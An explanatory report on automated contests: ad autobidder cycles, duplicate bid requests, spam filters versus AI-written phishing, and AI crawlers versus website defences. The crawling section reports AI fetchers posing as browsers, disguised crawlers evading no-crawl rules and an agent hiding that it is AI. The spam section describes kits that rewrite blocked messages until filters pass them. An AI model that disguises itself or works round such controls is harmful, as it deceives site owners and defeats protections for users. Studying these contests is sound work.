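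The model makes strong assumptions: the same slots are auctioned repeatedly, the targets never change, every autobidder predicts values and competition perfectly, and no advertiser has a budget. The cycles also depend on the auction format. In first-price auctions, the same autobidders always settle at a multiplier of 1, whatever the market's structure, so cycles are less of a concern for today's first-price display auctions than for second-price ones. But a single multiplier may not be the best strategy in a first-price auction, and autobidders that use a different strategy might behave differently.

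An advertiser might not notice a cycle. Paes Leme and colleagues show that as long as the multiplier stays within limits, the average return approaches the target over time, even if the bids never stop swinging.

### Unpredictable bidding

Autobidding can also be chaotic, as Anagnostides, Gemp and colleagues (2026), in *Chaos in Autobidding Auctions*, showed. In a chaotic system, tiny differences grow so fast that long-term prediction becomes impossible. One of their examples uses the same two advertisers and two slots. If both autobidders start with the same multiplier *m*, each wins its preferred slot, worth $2, for *m* dollars. After each round, the software multiplies *m* by e^(*η*(2 − *m*)), where *η* is the step size, which determines how strongly it reacts. The balance point is *m* = 2, and close to it each round multiplies any error by 1 − 2*η*:

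| Step size *η* | Factor near balance | Behaviour of the multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | −0.8 | Settles at 2 |
| 1.1 | −1.2 | Alternates between about 1 and 3 |
| 1.5 | −2 | Changes without a regular pattern |

With the two larger steps the correction is too strong, but the swings can't grow forever, because the formula cuts a high multiplier sharply.

This example depends on large steps and identical starting points. The chaos also disappears if the software keeps the multiplier at or above 1, which is sensible because a lower multiplier never helps the bidder. The multiplier then alternates between two values.

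The researchers also constructed a market in which autobidders that adjust continuously imitate Chua's circuit, an electronic circuit known for chaotic behaviour. They proved that the imitation can be as close as desired and checked numerically that it remains chaotic. The result shows that autobidders can behave chaotically, but the market needs a carefully chosen set of slots and minimum prices.

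Chaos does not necessarily reduce revenue. In the two-slot example, average revenue was the same as when the multipliers settled, but in another example both revenue and the value the advertiser received were much lower. That second example had only one autobidder, which faced fixed minimum prices, so erratic bids in a real market would not prove that bidders were reacting to one another.

### Evidence from live markets

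Recent field research shows that automated bidders affect one another, but not that they cycle or behave chaotically. *LACRM* (2026) describes two experiments on a large e-commerce advertising platform, each with about 100,000 advertisers. Changing how one advertiser bids can alter its competitors' results, which would distort an ordinary experiment. The researchers therefore sorted advertisers into 200 groups of close competitors and gave everyone in a group the same treatment. The experiments were designed to test changes to the platform, and the researchers did not look for cycles.

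Other recent work uses models and simulations. *Large-Scale Auto-bidding with Nash Equilibrium Constraints* (2025) criticises existing bidding methods for missing the collective effects of many autobidders, and notes that a market may settle into any of several states, some worse than others. *PlatformBid* (2026) tests bidding software using 48 simulated advertisers. One scenario doubles the budgets of seven advertisers, as might happen during a sale, and measures how the others fare.

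Cycles may be rare in practice because demand changes constantly and real autobidders adjust more cautiously than those in the models. They may also be hard for outsiders to detect because exchanges generally keep bids confidential. Overture's cycles are well documented largely because Yahoo gave researchers a year of bids.

### How budgets limit escalation

Advertisers' budgets limit how far automated bidders can drive up average prices, because bidding doesn't change those budgets. Suppose two advertisers with daily budgets of $100 each compete for 1,000 slots a day. Together they can spend at most $200, so if every slot sells, the average price can't exceed 20 cents, however often their software raises its bids.

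Most autobidders lower the multiplier when spending is ahead of plan and raise it when spending is behind. A 2007 proof showed that bidders who follow such a rule come close to a stable balance in simple first-price auctions. Its method added small random changes to the bidders' valuations to avoid instability, much as jitter spreads out retries. *Pacing Equilibria in Abstract Mechanisms* (2026) extends the result to other auctions in which payments rise sufficiently when all bids rise together.

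Budgets limit how much advertisers spend, but not how often their bids go up and down. They also don't limit the number of auctions, which has become a separate problem.

### One slot, many bid requests

Publishers often offer the same ad slot through many exchanges. Around 2024, websites started about 30 million ad auctions a second and worked with 24 exchanges on average, according to the research firm Jounce Media in AdExchanger's *The bidstream is a duplicative chaotic mess*. If each of 24 exchanges contacted ten buying platforms, a single slot would generate 240 bid requests.

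Resale also creates duplicate requests. A small exchange may offer a slot through a larger one that already has direct access to the publisher, so the larger exchange receives the same slot twice. Some sellers deliberately copy requests, for example to offer the same slot at different minimum prices. Digiday's *WTF is request duplication?* reports cases in which buying platforms received 5, 10 or even 20 requests for one slot.

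The research firm DataBeat examined the lists of authorised sellers that the 50,000 largest US publishers post online. In June 2026, the most established exchanges could reach 46% of their publishers' websites by more than one route, according to PPC Land's *Same ad slot bid twice*. Duplicate requests are possible on those websites, but the figure doesn't measure how many are sent. DataBeat also found that only about 2 requests in 1,000 led to an ad in May 2026. That rate doesn't measure duplication either, because even a single auction sends requests to many buyers who won't win.

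Sellers keep sending duplicate requests because a publisher that stops before its competitors do loses revenue. AdExchanger's *Attack Of The Clones* explains that buying software often treats a publisher with more requests as larger and more valuable, even if it has no more ad slots to sell. Buying platforms respond by filtering out requests to save on computing costs. Their filters favour the kinds of slot that sold well before, so smaller websites may never reach a buyer.

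This is an adaptive race, though people make many of the changes on both sides. It also resembles a retry storm, because each sender improves its own chances by adding to everyone's load. Budgets reduce the benefit of sending extra requests but do not stop them. Autobidders trying to avoid overspending bid less often in duplicate auctions, according to AdExchanger's *Conflicting truths about auction duplication*.

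Buyers, sellers and advertising technology companies have set up a council to bring more order to the roughly $200 billion automated advertising market, according to AdExchanger's *The Tech Lab's new Programmatic Governance Council*. Its members include the buying platform The Trade Desk and the exchange Magnite. PPC Land reports that the council's first priority is duplication.

The council works under IAB Tech Lab, which sets technical standards for online advertising. In September 2026 it published draft rules under which a seller would send each partner only one request per slot for each technical route between them. Rijo (2026), in *IAB Tech Lab sets rules to curb duplicate ad bid requests industry-wide*, notes that the rules are voluntary, so they don't remove the penalty for being the first seller to cut duplicate requests.

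The exchange PubMatic handles about 2.7 trillion bid requests a day. Since April 2026 it has charged publishers $1 per million requests above a set limit. At that rate, sending an extra copy of a request is still profitable if it raises the publisher's expected revenue by more than a ten-thousandth of a cent.

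## How do spammers and spam filters adapt to each other?

Spammers change their messages when filters block them, and filters then learn from the changed messages. Software now handles more of this process on both sides, although people still seem to invent the new tactics.

### How a filter learns from words

Early filters looked for suspicious words, and spammers responded with creative spellings, according to MCPmag's *Understanding Bayesian Analysis* (2003). In *A Plan for Spam* (August 2002), the programmer Paul Graham suggested that filters learn from examples instead. Such a filter counts how often each word appears in a few thousand spam messages and a few thousand legitimate ones, then combines the evidence from all the words in a new message.

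Suppose a filter was trained on 1,000 spam messages and 1,000 legitimate ones. If 200 of the spam messages contain "free" but only 20 of the legitimate ones do, the word multiplies the odds that a message is spam by 10. The filter starts at even odds, multiplies them by the factor for each word in the message that appeared in its training data, and blocks the message if the result exceeds 9 to 1 (a 90% probability).

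| Word | Legitimate messages with it | Spam with it, before | Factor | Spam with it, after | New factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| free | 20 | 200 | 10 | 200 | 10 |
| offer | 30 | 150 | 5 | 150 | 5 |
| meeting | 100 | 10 | 0.1 | 400 | 4 |
| thanks | 250 | 50 | 0.2 | 400 | 1.6 |

A message with "free" and "offer" has odds of 10 × 5, or 50 to 1, of being spam, and the filter blocks it. If the spammer adds "meeting" and "thanks", the odds fall to 50 × 0.1 × 0.2, or 1 to 1, and the message gets through. Other spammers do the same, and users report the spam that reaches them, so the filter's next training sample contains many spam messages with "meeting" and "thanks". After retraining, the same message scores 320 to 1, so the added words now make it easier to catch.

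The filter trained on the spammer's messages, and the spammer used the filter's decisions to work out what to change. This can also hurt legitimate senders. The filter used to put the odds that a real job email containing "offer", "meeting" and "thanks" was spam at 0.1 to 1. It now puts them at 32 to 1 and blocks the email.

Real filters can score the same word differently depending on where it appears. In Graham's *Better Bayesian Filtering*, "free" has a spam probability of 98% in the subject line but 65% in the body. Graham was confident that such filters would beat spam, because spammers can get around other barriers but still have to deliver their message. His first filter missed fewer than 5 spam messages in 1,000.

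### Two decades of tricks

*Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) describes how spammers soon learned to add innocent words and to break up suspicious ones with punctuation. When developers taught their filters to recognise these tricks, spammers moved on to others. Filters also began to check the sender's past record, or reputation, which doesn't depend on a message's wording. Spammers can respond by spreading their mail over many accounts and servers.

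Classifiers that learn from examples which features separate spam from other mail gradually took over from hand-written rules. But people still had to label new examples and retrain the classifiers. *Ensembles in Adversarial Classification for Spam* (2009) describes a group of classifiers that detects when its own performance may be declining and retrains itself. On blog data, this greatly reduced how often the classifiers had to be retrained.

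Spammers still use old tricks alongside new ones. A 2026 phishing campaign split financial words with invisible characters and sent up to 2.37 million emails per weekday, according to The Hacker News' *Phishing Campaign Sends Millions of Emails Using Invisible Unicode to Evade Filters* (2026). Phishing emails try to trick people into giving up passwords or money.

Park, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Modern Phishing Email Content*, examined 2.9 million phishing emails from June 2025 to June 2026. About 5% carried a PDF, which often contained the false story while the email itself gave little detail. This leaves little evidence for a filter that reads only the email's text. Among fake invoices, the share asking people to respond offline, for instance by phone, rose from 6.7% in 2015 to 46.9% in 2025. Senders may have done this to avoid filters that check links,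 but the counts don't confirm this, and 73% of all the phishing emails still asked the recipient to open a link.

### Spam filtering as a game

Dalvi and colleagues modelled the contest as a game between a filter and a spammer. The spammer knows exactly how the filter weighs each word and looks for the fewest changes that will get a message through. The spammer gains 20 points for a delivered message and loses 1 for each word added, so he adds up to 20 words if that is enough and otherwise leaves the message unchanged. The filter gains a point for each correct decision and loses one for each spam message it misses. It loses 10, 100 or 1,000 points for blocking a legitimate message, depending on the version of the game.

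The researchers then gave the filter the spammer's costs and methods. For each incoming message, this improved filter considers which spam messages a calculating spammer would have disguised in exactly this way, and adds up their probabilities. They tested both filters on 2,412 legitimate messages and 481 spam messages from a linguistics mailing list. With the penalty for blocking a legitimate message set at 10, the filters missed the following numbers of spam messages:

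| Spammer's options | Ordinary filter | Improved filter |
|---|---|---|
| No changes | 94 | not applicable |
| Add up to 20 words | 481 | 93 |
| Add up to 200 characters | 477 | 94 |
| Replace up to 20 words with synonyms | 408 | 164 |

Adding words defeated the ordinary filter completely. The improved filter did about as well against disguised spam as the ordinary one had done against undisguised spam, and it never blocked more than one legitimate message. After the spammer and the filter had each adapted, neither was much better off than at the start. The improved filter did less well in the synonym test, and in practice no filter has such precise information about a spammer's costs.

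The game also suggests why the race needn't escalate forever. A spammer has no reason to spend more on disguising a message than its delivery is worth, or to disguise it so heavily that it no longer sells anything. The value of delivery limits the race much as an advertiser's budget limits its bids. The filter is limited too, because stricter rules block more legitimate mail.

Dalvi and colleagues proved that a simplified version of the game always has a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies from which neither side can gain by changing alone. In that version, each possible disguise either costs one unit or is impossible. To find the equilibrium, both sides need the probability of every possible message, which real spammers and filters don't have.

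When the researchers let the two sides keep taking turns, with the spammer able only to add words, the filter's results alternated between two values. After retraining, the filter no longer treated the added words as signs of legitimate email, so the spammer dropped them. Few of them then appeared in spam, so the filter went back to treating them as signs of legitimate email, and the spammer started using them again.

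Randomness could break this alternation. Dritsoula et al. (2017) note that in many security games the equilibrium requires the defender to choose at random among several strategies. If a filter randomly varied the clues it used, spammers couldn't prepare for one particular version. Spam would continue even at such an equilibrium, and spammers would still pay to send it and defenders to filter it.

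### Who pays for better filters

Better filters can lead spammers to send more spam, so spam volume is a poor measure of which side is winning. Suppose a spammer needs 1,000 messages to reach inboxes to make one sale. If filters block 90% of messages, the spammer has to send 10,000. If they block 99%, the spammer has to send 100,000, and at 99.9%, a million. As long as sending costs almost nothing, the spammer can make up for a better filter by sending more, and people see as much spam as before. The mail provider then pays to receive and inspect the extra messages.

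If each message costs the spammer even a little, sending a million messages to make one sale may cost more than the sale earns, and the spammer gives up. A long-run rise in spam volume could therefore mean that filters are failing, or that they work well and sending is still cheap. To tell which, researchers would also need to know how much spam reaches inboxes. This is harder to count because a message that gets past the filter is usually recorded only if someone reports it.

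### What language models have changed

By April 2025, language models wrote at least 51% of the spam and 14% of the business email compromise messages in a large collection studied by Hao, Tran and colleagues (2025) in *Characterizing the Prevalence of LLM-Generated Malicious Emails*. Business email compromise is a fraud in which the attacker typically asks a senior employee to transfer money.

The researchers worked with the email security company Barracuda. Programs that detect AI writing often make mistakes, so the team tested theirs on emails sent before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, which people had almost certainly written. This gave them a good estimate of how often the detectors wrongly label human writing as AI. The AI-written share of spam jumped in March 2024 and has fluctuated since July 2024, DIGIT reports.

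*SoK* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2025) cites an industry report with a higher figure, in which 82.6% of phishing emails showed signs of AI use. That could cover much more than messages written by a model, so the two percentages don't show an increase.

Spammers seem to use AI mainly to polish their writing. Barracuda's *Half the spam in your inbox is generated by AI* (2025) describes AI-written messages as more formal than human ones, with fewer mistakes, but no more urgent. Some were reworded versions of the same email, which suggests attackers were testing which wording got through filters and attracted clicks. The sample included only emails Barracuda had detected, so it can't show whether AI-written spam gets past filters more often.

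Chen, Wu and colleagues tested that question more directly with ten phishing detectors, five from universities and five from industry. They scored each detector on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. Nine of the ten scored lower on AI-written phishing than on human phishing, and the tenth, a weak detector, improved from 0.22 to 0.27. The best detector on human phishing fell from 0.78 to 0.53. The AI-written and human-written emails came from different collections, so something other than AI authorship may explain part of the decline.

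They found that human-written phishing contains more persuasive language than ordinary human-written mail, which helps filters detect it. AI adds persuasive language to phishing, but it usually adds even more to legitimate messages, so the difference shrinks. This could be a lasting problem for filters, because ordinary users who polish their emails with AI may be unintentionally making phishing harder to detect.

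Language models also make it cheap to personalise phishing emails. Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, sent test emails to about 7,700 people as part of a university's security training. Models searched the web for information about each recipient and wrote a tailored email, at about 3 cents each. On average, 10.0% of recipients clicked, compared with 3.9% for generic emails written by people or models and 24.2% for emails that people had personalised by hand.

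Automatic personalisation thus costs about $3 and brings 6 more clicks per 100 recipients, or roughly 50 cents per extra click. In terms of the 2004 game, moves have become cheaper, so more disguises are worth trying. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* (2026) estimates that AI automation makes large campaigns up to 50 times more profitable.

### Filters that use language models

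The same study tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a language model from 2024, as a filter. The model detected phishing with 97.25% accuracy in a set of 381 emails and flagged no legitimate ones. The result is promising, but the test was so small that a filter that wrongly blocks one legitimate email in 200 could easily have passed it without such a mistake. That error rate would be serious for a provider that handles millions of messages.

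*The Phish, The Spam, and The Valid* (2025) tested two language models, Qwen-2.5-72B and Gemini-3.1-Pro, and found that they detected phishing well but struggled to separate spam from valid mail. That distinction is partly subjective, because a newsletter that one person signed up for may be junk to another. A model therefore needs to know something about the recipient, however well it understands the text.

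Security companies are also changing what they look for. Proofpoint now promotes detection based on a message's intent because AI has removed many of the familiar warning signs, according to The Hacker News' *Generative AI Is Erasing Behavioral Tells, Weakening Behavior-Only Detection, Proofpoint Reports* (2026), though this is a vendor's account of its own product. In an earlier case, Microsoft (2025) blocked a phishing campaign whose code an AI model had probably helped to disguise. Microsoft's AI tool flagged the code as too complex and wordy for a person to have written from scratch, so the disguise became a clue, like the innocent words in the example above.

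### How much of the race is automatic?

For a long time, spammers adapted slowly to filters. Early spammers got little feedback because blocked messages usually disappeared, as 150sec describes. More recent tools provide that feedback. In 2025 the security company Varonis described a kit that sent test messages and reported whether they had reached the inbox, but a person then had to decide what to change. A kit reported in November 2026 automatically rewrites blocked messages until they get through, according to Udinmwen's *New AI phishing engine plugs into six chatbots to rewrite blocked scams* (2026).

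Such a kit and a filter that retrains itself could form a loop that runs without anyone approving each change. Both exist, but none of these studies follows a kit and a filter as they adapt to each other over many rounds. The evidence for automatic rewording is therefore much stronger than the evidence for a fully automatic loop.

People still appear to make the larger changes, such as moving a message into a PDF or asking the victim to phone. Developers likewise decide when a filter should examine attachments or judge intent. In 2004, Dalvi and colleagues wrote that complete automation would never be possible because adversaries are resourceful and unpredictable. Their prediction has held for tactics, but it looks less secure for the wording of messages. In the spear-phishing study, fully automated emails had a click rate of 54%, and adding a person to the process raised it only to 56%.

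### Job applications written and screened by AI

A similar race can develop between people who aren't trying to deceive anyone. Job applicants use language models to write more applications, and employers use language models to sort through them all.

Suppose 100 people are looking for work and ten employers each interview ten of them. If everyone applies for two jobs, the employers receive 200 applications and half of them lead to an interview. If AI lets everyone apply for all ten jobs, there are 1,000 applications and only one in ten leads to an interview. The average applicant still gets one interview, but employers have five times as much to read, which gives them a reason to automate the screening. No one can safely cut back alone, because an applicant who went back to two applications would expect only a fifth of an interview. Applications stop growing once everyone has applied for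 every vacancy.

Screening software may also influence how people write. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (2025) simulated hiring by asking language models to choose from ten résumé summaries at a time. Candidates were more likely to make the shortlist if the screening model had written their summary than if a person had. The pattern appeared across occupations with GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.3-70B.

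This gives applicants a reason to use the same model as the employer, if they can identify it. The advantage would disappear once everyone did so, because the number of interviews wouldn't change. Applicants in the simulation couldn't adapt to the results, so it demonstrates the incentive for a race but not the race itself. Real applicants may adapt slowly because, much like the early spammers whose messages disappeared, they seldom learn why the software rejected them.

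## Why has web crawling become a contest between machines?

Web crawling has become a contest because AI has greatly increased the demand for web pages, which many sites can't afford or don't want to supply. Sites install software to block crawlers, and some crawlers then return under another name or from other addresses. As with spam filters, people still seem to choose most of the new tactics, but programs carry them out millions of times a day.

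### A request, not a barrier

A crawler downloads a web page, collects its links and then downloads the linked pages. Search engines use crawlers to build their indexes. Since 1994, site owners have been able to use a text file called robots.txt to list the pages that crawlers should avoid. But a crawler can ignore the file, which *terms.txt* (2026) calls a "preference signal", and download the pages anyway.

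Many crawlers follow robots.txt files. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (2025) cites research in which crawlers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Common Crawl, a public collection of web pages, respected them. But a study cited in *Get In, Decide, Prove* (2026) found that crawlers obey strict rules less than they obey lenient ones.

AI companies collect huge numbers of web pages to train models, and their assistants fetch individual pages to answer users' questions. Fetches prompted by users' questions grew more than fifteenfold during 2025 on the network of Cloudflare, a company that delivers and protects websites, according to figures cited in *Fetch, Read, Reuse* (Chen, Canini and colleagues, 2026).

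Sites used to accept crawling because search engines sent them visitors. AI answers may weaken that bargain. When the Pew Research Center recorded the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025, people clicked an ordinary Google result in 15% of visits without an AI summary and 8% of visits with one. They clicked a source cited in the summary in 1% of visits with a summary. Pew doesn't claim that the summaries caused the difference, but site owners have reacted as if the bargain had worsened. *Who sets the consent signal?* (2026) cites a survey of news sites in ten countries, in which 48% of the top sites were blocking OpenAI's crawlers by the end of 2023.

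### What crawlers cost Wikipedia

The burden of crawling is best documented at the Wikimedia Foundation, where the bandwidth used for images, videos and other media grew by 50% between January 2024 and April 2025. Mueller, Danis and Lavagetto (2025), in *How crawlers impact the operations of the Wikimedia projects*, attribute this largely to programs that collect images for AI models.

Bots made about 35% of Wikimedia's page views but at least 65% of its most expensive traffic. Wikimedia keeps copies of recently read pages in data centres near its readers, and fetching other pages from a core data centre costs more. People mostly read popular pages, whereas crawlers read everything. On these figures, a bot's page view produced more than three times as much expensive traffic as a person's.

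Crawlers also leave less spare capacity for sudden surges. They had already raised Wikimedia's normal level of traffic when former US president Jimmy Carter died in December 2024. So many people then watched a video of one of his debates that Wikimedia's network traffic doubled. Some of its internet connections filled up, and pages loaded slowly for some readers for about an hour.

In March 2026, the Wikimedia Foundation announced limits on automated requests across all its projects because the load was still unsustainable, according to Wikimedia's *Add support for new global API limits* (2026). In May, its Wikidata Query Service, which answers questions from the shared database, had a partial outage. The foundation later said that OpenAI agents seemed to have triggered it by visiting millions of pages and making hundreds of thousands of queries. According to Business Standard's *OpenAI's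 agents possibly tied to data service disruption in May* (2026), OpenAI said it was working with the foundation to analyse the activity.

Figures for the whole web are less certain. *AI bots now account for 13% of all web traffic* (Benjamin, 2026) reports data from the technology company 51Degrees, which also found that visits from these bots had risen by more than 60% in a year. These figures depend on how well the company recognises bots, including those that pose as people.

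A struggling site may receive even more requests. A server can tell a program how long to wait before trying again, but when Chen, Canini and colleagues set this delay to ten seconds, none of the AI services they tested waited and then retried. OpenAI's fetcher retried too early after one type of error and gave up after another. Anthropic's didn't retry at all, which also protects the server. After a general server error, one question to OpenAI's service produced three to eight requests, which could contribute to a retry storm if many users asked about the same site.

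### Blocking by name

Every crawler sends a name with its requests, and a site can refuse names it doesn't want. But the crawler's operator chooses the name. In tests between September and November 2026, Chen, Canini and colleagues found that OpenAI's and Anthropic's fetchers identified themselves, while xAI's gave the name of an ordinary browser. For a typical question, xAI's fetcher also sent six requests, while the others sent one each.

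In August 2025, Cloudflare accused Perplexity, an AI search company, of disguising its crawlers in this way. In *Perplexity is using stealth, undeclared crawlers to evade website no-crawl directives*, Corral, Singhal and colleagues describe how Cloudflare bought new domains that no search engine had indexed and banned all crawlers from them. When Cloudflare's engineers asked Perplexity about these sites, it gave detailed answers. The engineers concluded that after a site blocked Perplexity's declared crawlers, another program visited it, posing as the Chrome browser. They counted 3 to 6 million of these disguised requests a day, besides 20 to 25 million under Perplexity's own name. Cloudflare removed Perplexity from its list of verified bots and began blocking the disguised traffic.

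In its reply, *Agents or Bots?* (2025), Perplexity said that the 3 to 6 million requests attributed to it came from BrowserBase, an outside service that runs browsers for many customers, and that it used BrowserBase for fewer than 45,000 requests a day. It also argued that fetching a page to answer somebody's question isn't crawling, because the program acts for a person, much as a browser does.

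Both accounts could be partly right. A few requests through BrowserBase could explain Perplexity's answers about the test sites, even if BrowserBase's other customers sent most of the disguised traffic. By Perplexity's figures, its share of that traffic would be at most 1.5%. But Perplexity didn't explain in its reply how it got the content of the test sites. Cloudflare, which sells protection against bots, said only that it had recognised the traffic with machine learning and network signals, so outsiders can't check its count.

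The disagreement has since spread to OpenAI, which now says that robots.txt rules may not apply when a person starts the request. Cloudflare had earlier praised the company because ChatGPT's fetcher read robots.txt and stopped when the file banned it. In the 2026 tests, the same fetcher never requested the file, though Anthropic's fetcher still did. The test sites allowed all crawlers, so the tests don't show that ChatGPT's fetcher entered forbidden pages.

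### Limits, behaviour and puzzles

A rate limit, which caps how many requests a visitor can make in a given time, works well against a single source. Arch Linux's *Rate limit mediawiki API endpoint* describes a user who sent about 20 requests a second to the software project's wiki. The requests kept the server's processor fully occupied until a rate limit solved the problem.

Rate limits work less well when requests come from many addresses. In the 2026 tests, xAI's requests came from more than a thousand networks, and most of a sample of 100 did not come from data centres. Petrillo and Müller, in *Bot Traffic at Wikimedia*, report that some crawlers get around the foundation's limits. A stricter limit on each address may also block people who share one, for example at a university.

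Sites can also look at how visitors behave. Wikimedia noticed that only a fraction of its most expensive traffic ran the scripts on its pages as a browser would. Once sites use this clue, crawler developers have a reason to imitate browsers more closely. When Corral and colleagues published their findings about Perplexity, they predicted that the behaviour they had seen would almost certainly change in response, and that their own methods would have to change too.

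Other defences make each visit require more computation. Anubis, a free program, requires the visitor's browser to solve a small mathematical puzzle before it can load the site. If the puzzle takes a second, a person waits once and barely notices, but a crawler that appears as a new visitor for each of a million pages needs about 278 hours of processor time. At 5 cents an hour, that costs about $14. A large AI company can easily afford this, so the price alone will deter few crawlers.

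The puzzle stops programs that can't run scripts, but some of those programs are harmless. Chen, Canini and colleagues saw no sign that the fetchers of OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI ran scripts on the test pages. If that is also true elsewhere, the puzzle would block an AI assistant even when a person asked it to read a single page. It also blocks people who have switched off scripts, and people with slow phones wait longest.

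### Decoy pages

Cloudflare's AI Labyrinth, launched in March 2025, draws crawlers away from a site's real content. When Cloudflare detects a bot that ignores no-crawl rules, it adds hidden links that lead to AI-generated pages. Cloudflare's *Trapping misbehaving bots in an AI Labyrinth* (2025) describes the aim as slowing crawlers down, confusing them and wasting their resources. heise online's *AI labyrinth to ward off unwanted bots* notes that a developer had released a similar tool, Nepenthes, two months earlier.

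The decoys also help Cloudflare recognise bots. People can't see the links, so a visitor that follows them is almost certainly a program. According to eWeek, Cloudflare feeds information about these visitors back into the machine-learning system it uses to detect other crawlers. The reports describe only Cloudflare's side of the contest, but a crawler that learned to avoid decoys would give Cloudflare a reason to make them harder to recognise, and much of this race could run without people.

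### When neither side stops

A crawler can also get lost on a site that isn't trying to trap it. Suppose an events calendar has a page for each month, with a link to the next month. The site creates each page when a visitor asks for it, so there is no last page. A crawler that follows every link will keep asking for another month, and the site will keep supplying one:

| Requests per second | Pages after a day | Calendar has reached |
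|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 8,640 | 720 years ahead |
| 1 | 86,400 | 7,200 years ahead |
| 20 | 1,728,000 | 144,000 years ahead |

The last row uses the rate that overloaded the Arch Linux server. None of these pages is likely to contain an event, but the site has to create and send every one.

Each calendar page leads to one more request, so the loop gain is 1 and this is a repeating loop. If every page contained ten new links instead, the crawler's list of pages to visit would grow by nine with each download. At one request a second, the list would reach about 778,000 pages after a day. The site would still receive only one request a second, and its load would grow only if the crawler sped up to work through the list.

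A limit on either side ends the loop. A crawler that takes at most 10,000 pages from any site would stop in under three hours at one request a second. A calendar that stops two years ahead would offer it only 24 future months. Without either limit, the loop continues until somebody notices, a rate limit blocks the crawler or the server fails.

Chen, Canini and colleagues tested fetchers on a related case, an endless chain of redirects. OpenAI's fetcher stopped after following one redirect, Anthropic's after nine, and xAI's after making 57 to 77 requests in parallel. The test doesn't show how a crawler that collects pages for training would handle an endless calendar.

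AI Labyrinth can lead to the same exchange, but it is a less clear case of a runaway loop because Cloudflare wants the crawler to waste time on decoys. In the calendar case, neither the calendar's owner nor the crawler's operator wants a page for the year 9000.

### Signed identity and payment

A crawler can prove who sent it by adding a cryptographic signature to its requests. Web Bot Auth, a proposed standard for doing this, lets a site block or admit a company's crawlers without relying on a name that anyone can copy. OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent was already signing its requests in 2025. But signatures can't identify the owner of a crawler that doesn't use them, so a site still has to decide what to do with unsigned visitors, most of whom are people.

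Once a site can identify who is crawling it, it can charge for access. Wikimedia has signed paid-access deals with Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and others. *Mining the commons* compares these deals to fencing off common land for private gain, because volunteers created the content, though it acknowledges that charging heavy users can look like common sense.

Deciding what to charge for is also hard. Chen, Canini and colleagues found that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI all reused pages fetched for one customer to answer another. If a publisher charges a cent per fetch and the service uses the copy for 1,000 answers, the publisher earns only a cent, though the reuse also spares the publisher's server 999 requests. A publisher worried about server costs should welcome this, but one that relies on advertising loses readers whether or not the copy is reused.

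### Who bears the costs

Small sites have less spare capacity and fewer engineers than Wikimedia. In January 2025, OpenAI's crawlers visited Triplegangers, a company that sells 3D models, so often that its online shop went down, according to *AI crawlers are making even the most generous websites miserable*. Open-source projects face similar problems, and according to Techdirt's *AI Crawlers Are Harming Wikimedia, Bringing Open Source Sites To Their Knees* (2025), they can't practically sue the crawlers' operators.

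Defences shift some of the burden to human visitors, who have to solve puzzles or may be blocked by mistake. Archives and researchers also rely on crawlers. In *The Free and Open Web Is Under Attack at the IETF*, Noble (2026) accepts that AI bots can take sites offline, but warns that restrictions on them could also stop the Internet Archive from preserving pages and journalists from investigating companies. Wikimedia can't easily tell one bot from another, so limits meant for a few careless crawlers can affect everyone who reuses its content.

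Blocking may also affect what AI systems collect. Research cited in *Who sets the consent signal?* found that among news sites with a robots.txt file, 60.0% of reputable ones banned at least one AI crawler, compared with 9.1% of misinformation sites. A crawler that obeys these files will therefore have more trouble collecting reliable news than misinformation.

### Have defences reduced the traffic?

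Defences can protect a particular site, as the rate limit at Arch Linux did, but there is little evidence that they reduce crawling overall. Some of the traffic moves elsewhere. When Cloudflare blocked Perplexity's disguised requests, Perplexity drew on other sources, including other websites, and gave less specific answers. Other sites may therefore have received the requests instead.

Wikimedia's *Responsible Use of Infrastructure* compares blocking bots to whac-a-mole. The foundation's load was still unsustainable a year after its 2025 warning, but demand grew throughout that time, and the load might have been much higher without blocking. To separate the effect of blocking from the growth in demand, researchers would need to compare similar sites with and without a defence, and track the same crawlers across both.

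Bulk downloads could reduce crawler traffic, but probably would not remove most of it. In a comment under the article by Mueller and colleagues, an experienced Wikipedia editor noted that Wikimedia had offered no bulk download of its media files for more than a decade. The foundation's updated rules limited downloads of these files to 25 megabits a second. If the 144 million files averaged 3 megabytes each, a crawler that followed the rules would need more than four years to copy them all, which gives its operator a strong reason to break them. Mueller replied that bots also scraped content that was already available in bulk, partly because companies prefer one tool that works on every site.

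### Standards and courts in late 2026

Robots.txt became a formal internet specification in 2022. Engineers at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets technical standards for the internet, have been working on extensions to it. Noble objects that some companies are trying to write their business models into these standards. Even if the engineers agreed on an extension, crawlers could ignore it unless laws, contracts or blocking software backed it up.

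Courts have not settled the matter either. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (2025) cites a legal analysis arguing that ignoring robots.txt may have legal consequences. In August 2026, a US federal appeals court set aside a preliminary order that a retailer had won against an AI shopping agent, according to *Get In, Decide, Prove*. The agent worked inside its users' own accounts, and its developer had chosen not to give it a name identifying it as AI. A preliminary order applies only while a case continues, so the ruling didn't decide whether an agent may hide that it is AI.

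Infrastructure companies are also setting rules. One large network now blocks AI agents by default from pages with advertisements on newly added domains. This gives small sites protection they couldn't build themselves, but one company's classification of a visitor can then determine which parts of the web that visitor can reach.

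## What happens when generated content is tuned to ranking systems?

When content programs adjust their output to a ranking system, pages tend to become more alike, and the ranking system may learn from content designed to score well. Experiments have demonstrated the separate steps of this loop, and at least one has connected them. Some of the clearest figures from outside the laboratory come from music streaming, where generated songs now make up about half of one service's new uploads on peak days but attract few genuine listeners. People trying to make money seem to drive most of the growth in these uploads.

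### A ranker that learns from clicks

A ranking system, or ranker, decides the order of search results or which songs and videos a service recommends. Many rankers learn from what users click, play or buy. *Bias Mitigation for AI-Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (2025) describes how this amplifies an existing imbalance, because only recommended items gather the feedback that becomes training data.

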